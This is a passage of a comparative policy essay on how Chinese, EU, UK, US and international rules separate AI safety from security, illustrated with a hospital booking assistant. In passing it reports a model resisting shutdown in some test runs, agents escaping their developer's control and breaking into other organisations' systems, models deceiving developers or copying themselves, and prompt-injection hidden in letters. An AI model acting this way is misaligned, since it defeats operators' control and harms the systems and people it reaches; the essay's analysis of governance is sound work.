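TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) replaced the list of attributes with a list of inherent and application risks. Inherent risks lie in the technology itself, in its models and algorithms, its data, and the surrounding AI systems. Application risks arise from the technology's use and affect cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking, and ethics.

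The framework classifies most risks by the location of the weakness, whether or not there is an attacker. Its inherent risks include adversarial attacks, model theft, training data poisoning and backdoors, as well as bias and hallucinations. The entry on robustness lists changing conditions and malicious interference in the same sentence. The table compares the framework's classes with the notions of internal and external security.

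| Event | Class in version 1.0 | Internal or external security? |
|---|---|---|
| A practice adopts a new letter template | Inherent (robustness) | Internal |
| A letter contains a hidden instruction | Inherent (adversarial attack) | External |
| A contractor copies the model | Inherent (stealing and tampering) | External |
| A foreign government stops the export of chips | Inherent (supply chain) | Neither |
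| A clerk pastes patients' letters into a public chatbot | Application (leakage through improper use) | Neither, as long as nobody exploits the leak |
| A fraudster uses a sound assistant to deceive patients | Application (crime) | Neither |
| An AI system acquires outside resources and tries to seize control | Application (ethics) | Internal |

The hidden instruction and the new template belong together because risks are grouped by where they arise, and both exploit something the model does badly. For the same reason, a leak caused by an intruder is classed as an inherent risk, while one caused by a careless clerk is an application risk.

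It explains less well where TC260 placed the risks of chip supply and loss of control. An export ban on chips is a foreign government's decision, not a flaw in the technology, unless "the technology" includes everything it depends on. A system that copies itself and resists its operators does seem to have a fault of its own, but TC260 listed this risk last among the ethical risks, after the effects of AI on employment and education. Perhaps in 2024 TC260 still saw it as a distant social concern rather than an engineering problem.

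The countermeasures don't strictly follow the division between inherent and application risks either. TC260 lists tampering as an inherent risk but places the mechanism for preventing tampering with a running model among the measures for application risks. Those measures also include a controllability rule that AI systems should not provide services beyond their preset scope.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by an expert whom the European standards bodies post to China, describes three main changes:

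- A new class of derivative risks covers the wider effects of using AI on a large scale, such as lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies, and damage to education.
- Five risk levels run from low through moderate, considerable and major to extremely serious. The level depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches.
- The safety guidelines now follow the life cycle. In version 1.0 they addressed developers, service providers and users separately.

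The life-cycle guidance is fairly concrete, with more than thirty measures by the count in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. They include keeping the ability to return to an earlier version of a model, checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, and logging during operation. The first would have helped the hospital's supplier with a bad update and the second with a doctored software library, so the guidance serves both internal and external security.

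Geopolitechs also claims that version 1.0 already had derivative risks, but TC260's text has only the two classes. Geopolitechs may have read the new scheme back into the old document. It lists flaws in chips and software among version 2.0's application risks, whereas version 1.0 counted them as inherent. Lin Yuchen (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, similarly places vulnerabilities under application security in version 2.0 and leaves adversarial attacks among the technical issues, next to bias and robustness. If these summaries are right, TC260 has narrowed "inherent" to cover the model and its data but not the software around them.

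The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2026), a state research institute under China's industry ministry, draws the boundary in much the same place. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (roughly, "Research report on AI safety governance") uses *neisheng anquan*, some Chinese academics' term for inherent security. The category includes hallucinations, which CAICT found in more than 10% of the outputs of language models and more than 30% of those of models that also handle images. It also includes jailbreaks, because anyone who can write a sentence can now attempt one. But CAICT ranks it among the derivative problems of application when a popular program for running models leaves a network port open without a password by default. An attacker exploits a weakness in both cases, and the only difference is whether that weakness is in the model or in the software that runs it.

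CAICT disagrees with version 1.0 of the framework about loss of control. It cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and counts this as a problem of inherent security. Version 2.0 also gives the subject more weight. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that a new appendix starts with the principle that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and that the framework proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures are much closer to a pause button than the records and tests of 2019.

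### What is binding in China

Neither version of the framework is binding. Sheehan and Singer explain that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, guided the project. According to them, TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released version 2.0. Companies such as Alibaba and Huawei took part. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect within another nine months. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on risk levels.

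China's industry ministry has its own standards committee, which published a separate guide to AI safety standards in July 2025. Responsibility within the Chinese government is therefore less unified than the use of one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security might suggest.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025 and expresses the framework's ideas as requirements. It covers generative AI services for the public, mainly those that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under consecutive clauses, providers must make outputs more accurate and reliable, and monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. They must also look for backdoors, keep training and operation in separate environments, and have backups.

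This standard uses "reliability" in yet another sense. A provider improves it by formatting answers sensibly and raising the share of useful content. An assistant that answers the same question differently each day could meet this standard's definition but would fail the usual engineering one.

The standard gives exact figures mostly for prohibited content. It lists 31 types of risk, starting with incitement to subvert state power, and at least 90% of sampled outputs must contain none of them. Testers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, a list of at least 10,000 keywords, and 500 questions that the model must refuse to answer. Providers may not collect training data from a source whose content is more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy". The standard also requires measures for accuracy and resistance to attacks, but sets no comparable pass mark for them. Inaccurate and unhelpful answers come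 last in the list of risks, mainly as a concern for services such as medical information. This fits Sheehan and Singer's judgement that control over politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules.

The standard is recommended but not compulsory, as its GB/T designation indicates. But providers of public services have a strong reason to follow it, because it supports the registration they have to complete. Its American translators still doubt that anyone can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

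The registration duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have been in force since August 2023. The measures also require providers to improve the accuracy and reliability of their services' output. In 2026 the regulator added rules for AI that imitates human companions. CAICT described the draft as the first systematic rules for such services, and the *South China Morning Post* reported that the rules would take effect on 15 July.

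China's highest-ranking AI provision is now in its Cybersecurity Law. The amended law came into force on 1 January 2026. Under its new Article 20, summarised in the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the state will support AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and will encourage the use of AI to improve cybersecurity. CADE's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight* adds that the amendments strengthen ethical oversight and risk monitoring. According to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025), the change marks a shift away from a single comprehensive AI law, which had stalled.

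Article 20 mostly promises support, but the amendment also raises the maximum fines for operators that neglect their cybersecurity duties. For operators of critical infrastructure, the maximum was 1 million yuan and is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the consequences are especially grave. For other operators, it was 100,000 yuan and is now 2 million yuan if the consequences are grave, such as a large-scale data leak. A Chinese hospital that neglected its defences and lost its patients' letters could face a heavy fine under this law. If its assistant booked a tumour patient into an appointment eight weeks away, the patient would have to rely on other laws, such as those on medical liability.

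### European Union: separate paragraphs for failures and attacks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to the division between internal and external security, although it uses neither term. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle, and Article 14 requires human oversight.

| Provision | What it requires | In the hospital |
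|---|---|---|
| Article 15(3), accuracy | The provider states the level of accuracy and how it measured it | The instructions give the share of letters booked correctly |
| Article 15(4), robustness | The system withstands errors, faults and inconsistencies, in itself or its surroundings | A new letter template |
| Article 15(5), cybersecurity | The system withstands unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities | A line in white type |
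| Article 14, oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system | A pause button for the clerk |

The European Union's paragraph on cybersecurity lists data poisoning, the poisoning of components trained by someone else, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The EU therefore treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter, whereas China classes them as an inherent risk, alongside bias. The EU list also includes "model flaws", which can exist without an attacker, so the paragraph is not entirely consistent. This probably matters little, because the same provider has to comply with all the paragraphs.

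Article 14 requires the provider to build in a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If these duties had applied to the runaway bookings, the supplier would have had to give the hospital a way to stop them, and the hospital would have had to make sure that someone on the night shift could use it.

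But they would apply only if the assistant counted as high-risk. The Act puts AI for emergency patient triage, hiring and credit scoring in this category. It also includes AI in products that need outside assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. An assistant that judges the urgency of referral letters might well count as such a device, while one that only finds free slots probably would not.

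The high-risk duties have also not started yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay that would depend on whether the supporting standards were ready, with 2028 as the outer limit, as CAICT notes. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moves the start to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). If the hospital's assistant is a medical device, Article 15 will not apply to it until 2028.

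Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many products, have applied since August 2025. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise high-risk systems.

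Providers can show that they meet Article 55 by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Its "Safety and Security" chapter has one commitment on safety mitigations and another on security mitigations. Safety mitigations must withstand jailbreaks and attempts by users to train away a model's safeguards. Security mitigations protect the weights against theft and unauthorised access, including by insiders. Prompts designed to trick a model are therefore a safety problem under the code, although they count as a cybersecurity problem under Article 15.

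The code's separation of safety mitigations from security mitigations makes practical sense, because the people who train a model's refusals can also make them harder to break, while protecting the model's files is work for other specialists. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy for an invented company, draws mainly on this chapter of the code and makes the same separation. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also asks companies to guard against models that try to copy themselves outside the company's systems, and it places this under security, in effect treating the model as a possible insider threat.

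### United Kingdom: security in two senses

The British government initially treated internal and external security together. Its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, made "safety, security and robustness" one of five principles that existing regulators were to apply in their own fields without a new law.

Two years later the UK government separated them again. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in January 2025, treats AI security as a subset of cyber security. Its 13 principles run from secure design to the disposal of data and models. Under them, organisations should assess threats, protect their supply chains, record their prompts and monitor how a system behaves. The principle on human responsibility says that designers should make human oversight possible, so the code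 also covers part of controllability. It is not mainly meant for cases like the misread letter template, which involved no attack.

The code is voluntary. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. According to CAICT, a House of Lords bill to create a separate AI authority had passed its first reading, a formal introduction without debate, in March 2025. British hospitals do have binding duties under other laws. Data protection law requires "security of processing", where "security" includes protection against accidental loss and disclosure as well as theft. A hospital whose AI assistant sends a patient's letter to the wrong address may therefore have broken a security rule even though nobody attacked the system.

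In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech but on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse. CAICT interprets the new name as a sign of a shift from broad risks to practical ones.

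The institute's work only partly supports that reading. Most of the risks in the announcement involve criminals or hostile states using AI against others, but AISI's 2026 studies of GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 concerned models that exceeded their task, which is a failure of internal security. AISI seems to use "security" to mean how serious a danger is for the country, regardless of whether anyone intends it. The institute is a research body and cannot forbid a company to release a model.

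### United States: separate definitions and voluntary promises

NIST, the American standards institute, treats internal and external security separately in its 2023 AI risk management framework. The framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI include "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient", along with others such as privacy and fairness.

The NIST framework defines a safe system as one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. It mentions the ability to shut down or modify a misbehaving system under safety, so controllability belongs there. A secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability by protecting against unauthorised access and use. Robustness comes under "valid and reliable". The hospital's new template, missing pause button and stolen records would therefore fall under three different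 headings.

The term "resilient" complicates this arrangement. NIST calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or return to normal afterwards, and it treats resilience as one part of security. A flood in the server room therefore falls under "secure and resilient", although nobody caused it. This makes sense to an engineer, because the same backup saves the bookings after a flood or a break-in.

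The framework is voluntary. NIST also houses the federal body that tests advanced models. In June 2025, the Department of Commerce renamed this body from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". According to CAICT, it is industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Its tasks include evaluating models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and looking for backdoors in foreign systems.

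CAISI combined these interests in its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025. It compared their abilities with those of American models and tested how easily an attacker could hijack them. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which is a matter of content rather than internal or external security.

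On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The controls and audits could cover accidents as well as attacks, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing.

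In the United States, binding rules come from the states and from laws for particular industries. Federal health privacy rules, for example, require hospitals to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient records. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

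The term "critical safety incident" covers both internal and external security. It includes loss of control over a model and theft of or tampering with its weights, but only if someone is killed or injured as a result. Stealing a leading model's weights and only storing them on a server therefore doesn't qualify. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so only the deception provision might apply to an incident like that, and lawyers could argue about whether a cybersecurity test was designed to provoke deception.

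CAICT describes the Californian act as a weaker version of a bill that the state's governor had vetoed. It also notes that in December 2025 New York's governor signed a law covering the most advanced models. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What each arrangement may overlook

| | China | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
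|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Words** | *Anquan* for both notions | "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity"; "safety and security" in the code | "Cyber security of AI"; "AI security" | "Safe"; "secure and resilient"; "valid and reliable" |
| **Where the line falls** | Between weaknesses in the technology, problems in its use, and effects on society | Between faults and unauthorised third parties; in the code, between a model's behaviour and access to its weights | Attackers in the code; severity of harm at AISI | Between danger to people and unauthorised access, with accidents under "resilient" |
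| **Who is responsible** | Cyberspace Administration, with TC260; the industry ministry | AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for high-risk systems | Sector regulators; AISI tests models | NIST and CAISI advise and test; states and sector regulators enforce |
| **What is binding** | Cybersecurity Law; rules on generative and companion AI | AI Act, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Data protection and product law; no AI statute | State laws on advanced models; laws for sectors such as health |

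In China, internal and external security are both hard to overlook because the same committee, and often the same page, deals with both. Ordinary unreliability in systems that the public never talks to is more likely to be missed. The generative AI standard applies to services offered to the public, and its most exact measures concern what those services say about politics and other prohibited subjects, so it has little bearing on a booking assistant used behind a hospital's front desk. Sorting risks by whether they arise inside or outside the system can also obscure the need for different tests. An engineer who finds changing conditions and malicious interference under one heading may test a model on a thousand ordinary letters and conclude that it can handle both.

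The precise wording of the EU's AI Act leaves gaps. Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties". Read literally, this omits an employee who uses a valid password to sabotage a system, though other risk-management duties would probably cover that case. It is also unclear who the third party is when another company's AI agent breaks in without being told to. The larger gap is that Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and these have until at least December 2027 to comply.

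In the United Kingdom, a failure like the hospital's misread template is nobody's main concern. The cyber security code mainly covers attacks, and AISI focuses on severe harm from advanced models. Dealing with such failures is left to the hospital's own staff and, if the assistant counts as a medical device, the medical device regulator. These small failures may well hurt more patients in a year than any attack, but no national AI body is responsible for counting them.

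NIST's definitions are more complete than the others, but federal law does not require companies to follow them. The state laws apply only to the largest developers and focus on catastrophes. An American hospital that wants a reliable AI assistant therefore has to require reliability in its contract with the supplier, and it could use NIST's headings as a checklist.

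## International agreements and technical standards

A hospital can write NIST's headings into its contract, but the same words may have other meanings in the supplier's country. International texts mostly avoid this problem by naming both safety and security in one phrase, such as "robust, secure and safe". Governments can sign such a phrase without agreeing on the boundary between the two, and each can then decide what the phrase requires.

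### Three texts that name both notions

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the most specific wording. Its *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* covers reliability, robustness and controllability as well as attacks. Under the principle, AI systems should work appropriately throughout their life cycle, in normal use and under "foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions", and pose no unreasonable safety or security risks. People should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way.

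The OECD explains robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, "including digital security risks". A single term therefore covers both the hospital's new letter template and the line in white type, as in TC260's framework. The OECD calls robustness, security and safety "interlinked" and gives the example of connected cars, which poor digital security can make unsafe.

It also recommends traceability, which means keeping records of where data came from and how they were cleaned, but not necessarily keeping the data themselves. With such records, the hospital could investigate a wrong booking without storing a second copy of the patients' letters that someone could steal.

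The principle is part of a Recommendation that OECD governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. The original wording mentioned only safety risks, and the revision added security risks and the ability to override a system. A Recommendation isn't legally binding, and the OECD lets governments determine how far existing law, such as consumer protection, already defines which risks are unreasonable.

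The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States led the effort, and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored the non-binding text, according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. The resolution mainly concerns development. According to the United Nations' summary, the Assembly resolved to close digital divides and promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI in order to reach the 2030 development goals sooner.

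The resolution explains the whole phrase through a list of qualities, including reliable, explainable and privacy-preserving, without defining "safe" and "secure" separately. It does not cover military AI. It encourages states to promote testing before deployment and ways for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents. Under such a scheme, the clerk who saw the runaway bookings and a researcher who discovered the trick with white type could report to the same place.

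Of the three texts, only the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, is separate from the European Union. Article 12 of the convention, headed "Reliability", commits countries to measures that promote reliable AI systems and trust in their outputs. These measures "could include" requirements for adequate quality and security, so security requirements are optional. Countries don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope.

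The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union had ratified it on 15 May 2026. The EU isn't a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June, when Albania signed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* includes Albania's signature but shows no date on which the convention takes effect for the EU, so the treaty did not yet bind anyone at that point.

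### Whether cyber security comes first

In 2023 the British NCSC, its American counterpart CISA and cybersecurity agencies from 16 other countries jointly issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development* for providers of AI systems. The guidelines reverse the order of Article 12 by describing cyber security as "a necessary precondition" for AI to be safe, reliable and fair, among other qualities.

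Taken literally, this is wrong. A program that sorts letters on an offline computer in an unlocked office has almost no security, but if nobody tampers with it, it may still sort every letter correctly for years. Perfect security would not be enough either. Suppose the hospital's assistant gives 40 patients a year the wrong slot because it misreads letters, and two more because somebody interferes with it. Perfect cyber security would prevent only the two errors caused by interference.

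The claim is easier to defend when it is about evidence. If the hospital tests the assistant on 1,000 letters and finds an error rate of 2%, that figure applies to the weights and software it tested. If a stranger could replace either without anyone noticing, the hospital would have no reason to keep relying on the figure. So wherever attackers can reach a system, nobody can vouch for its safety without protecting its integrity. The argument is weaker for fairness. The eye clinic gets poor results because it supplied few training letters, and better security would not improve them.

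France's ANSSI, one of the agencies behind the guidelines, excludes wrong answers and hallucinations from its definition of AI cybersecurity and assigns them to a different field.

Some of the recommended measures do help against accidents. Providers should restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger, add fail-safes where necessary, and be able to restore the system to a known good state. When they assess threats, they should consider what happens if a component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". A hospital that followed this advice might well have limited the damage from the runaway bookings.

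Other advice is useful only against attackers and can conflict with safety. NCSC and CISA advise that systems give usable answers without revealing unnecessary detail to a potential attacker. A confidence score for each of the assistant's bookings would help clerks pick out the doubtful ones. But if senders could see the score too, an attacker could use it to improve a malicious letter step by step. The hospital can prevent this by showing the score only to clerks, but it has to anticipate the problem.

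The guidelines are voluntary. They ask providers to take responsibility for security further down the supply chain, because users usually can't see enough of a system to judge its risks.

### Where malicious use belongs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the scientific evidence on AI safety. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It does not bind governments, but it shows how broadly "safety" can be defined.

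The 2025 edition defined the safety of an AI system as the avoidance of harmful outcomes, such as dangerous information given to users, malicious use of the system, and costly malfunctions. It defined security as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. Under these definitions, a harmful outcome is a safety failure whoever caused it, and also a security failure if someone interfered with the system.

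The 2026 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (effects on society as a whole, such as those on jobs). Malfunctions include unreliability and loss of control, so they roughly match internal security. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks carried out with the help of AI, and help with biological weapons. Attacks on AI systems themselves have no separate category, so in this scheme the theft of a model's weights matters mostly because of what the thief might do with them.

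The fraudster who deceives patients with his own, properly working assistant falls outside both internal and external security, but within the report's concept of safety. This broad concept seems right for advising governments, which have to deal with the fraud whatever they call it. It is less useful to the supplier's engineers, who can't fix someone else's assistant.

### Who writes the technical standards

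Standards bodies turn the general language of international agreements into requirements that a company can check. ISO and IEC have a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1. Two of its subcommittees do most of the work in this area: SC 42, which covers AI, and SC 27, which covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy for all kinds of computer systems. In Europe, ETSI, a standards body with roots in telecommunications, has a separate committee on securing AI.

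| Property | Who writes the standard | Main documents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of neural networks | SC 42 | ISO/IEC 24029, parts 1 and 2 | Published 2021 and 2023 |
| Controllability | SC 42 | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published 2024 |
| Functional safety of systems that use AI | SC 42 | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024, as a report without requirements |
| Management of AI and its risks | SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | Published 2023 |
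| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of an organisation's information | SC 27 | ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 | Current editions from 2022 |
| Threats specific to AI systems | SC 27 | ISO/IEC 27090 | Still a draft in 2025 |
| Privacy in AI systems | SC 27 | ISO/IEC 27091 | Still a draft in 2025 |
| Basic security of AI models and systems | ETSI | EN 304 223 | Published by early 2026, after a technical specification in 2025 |

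The division follows internal and external security quite closely, though neither subcommittee uses those words. Some work still involves both subcommittees. Engineers need SC 27's methods for passwords and access rights to ensure that only authorised staff can send the stop command. A hidden instruction in a letter is a threat to the system and so a matter for SC 27, but SC 42's robustness experts also study the weakness it exploits.

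ETSI's standard is based on the British code of practice for AI cyber security and keeps its 13 principles. It covers threats such as poisoned data and indirect prompt injection, from a system's design to the end of its life. Companies can adopt it voluntarily, but following it doesn't show that a system meets Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act's requirements on high-risk systems.

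ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 are standards for managing an organisation. A supplier with a 27001 certificate has shown an auditor that it identifies and treats risks to its information, and one with a 42001 certificate has shown that it manages its AI work in an orderly way. Neither certificate shows what share of letters the assistant books correctly or what share of hidden instructions it obeys, so the hospital has to ask for those test results separately.

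### The nuclear precedent

Separate treaties have covered nuclear safety and nuclear security for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses "nuclear safety" to mean proper operation and the prevention of accidents, and "nuclear security" to mean protection against theft, sabotage and other malicious acts.

In the 1970s governments worried that terrorists might steal nuclear material, particularly in transit. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, requires countries to guard such material during international transport and to make its theft a crime. An amendment agreed in 2005 extended these duties to cover material within a country and the sabotage of power plants, but it took effect only in 2016. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. Its members report on their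 civil nuclear power plants and review one another's reports every three years.

The two communities grew apart partly because they handle information differently. Safety engineers publish accounts of their accidents because operators in one country may learn from a faulty valve in another, while guards keep their plans secret because intruders could exploit a published gap in a fence. The two groups also answer to different authorities. Governments accepted international review of reactor safety but regarded protection against terrorists as a national matter for police and intelligence services.

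Planning safety and security separately led to conflicts inside nuclear plants. A heavy locked door delays a saboteur, but it also delays the crew that has to reach a pump in an emergency. Other features serve both purposes, such as a thick concrete containment building, which holds radioactive material in and keeps attackers out. In its *Fundamental Safety Principles* of 2006, the IAEA asked for safety and security measures to be designed together so that neither weakens the other. Its safety advisers published a report in 2010 on the interface between safety and security at nuclear power plants. The IAEA left the treaties and professions separate but asked specialists in the two fields to consult each other before installing such features.

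This also applies to AI, where a pause button poses the same problem as the door, but much else does not. Inspectors can detect the theft of nuclear fuel by weighing and counting what remains, whereas nothing is missing after someone copies a model's weights. Reactor operators also run a few hundred large plants whose designs change slowly, while a supplier may update a hospital's AI assistant every month.

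The nuclear safety and security communities are also both trying to prevent the same thing, a release of radiation, and they can measure it. AI has no common measure for a missed tumour, a leaked diagnosis and a hijacked mailbox, so a safety team and a security team may disagree about which is worst. Unlike a reactor, an AI system can also try to escape its containment. The IAEA's definition of security assumes a human adversary, so it doesn't clearly cover agents like those that OpenAI lost control of in July 2026.

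### The channel between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials discussed that incident during talks on AI in September 2026. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, but the White House uses "super intelligence" or "SI", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where China's State Council uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

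The quoted passages don't define an "incident". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the best indication of its meaning after talks with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent wanted both sides to agree on the leading dangers and named "uncontrollable agents" and "cyber non-state actors". The talks were therefore about both accidents and attacks. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes the American proposal as covering incidents that could threaten national security, a threshold based on severity rather than intent.

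Outside experts also expect the planned US-China AI incident channel to cover both accidents and attacks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Her colleague Kyle Chan gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

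Chan's example shows why a channel for accidents alone would not work well. The hospital's engineers would see strange logins and damaged files, which look the same whether or not anyone ordered the attack. A quick message from the other government, saying that the agent had escaped from one of its companies and how to block it, could limit the damage and prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. To be believed, an honest government would have to share evidence such as logs, which might reveal how its best models work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

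The nuclear treaties include a more developed version of such a channel. A 1986 convention requires a country to notify others of an accident if radioactive material may cross a border and affect another country's safety, and to give the accident's time, place and nature. Countries can also detect an accident themselves, as Sweden did when its monitors picked up radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced anything. By contrast, when Anthropic reached two organisations that its models had broken into, neither had noticed the intrusion.

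AI companies may therefore be the only ones who know about an incident. Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring these companies to report incidents, and then a shared threshold for alerting each other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

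Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement "firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement on controllability did not appear in any written statement released after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers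 little results*, 2026).

Xi's remark about the risks of AI could refer to accidents or attacks. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he calls on China and the US to guard against the "safety risks" of AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes what appears to be the same sentence from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, but with the words "security risks". Xi presumably used the word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security.
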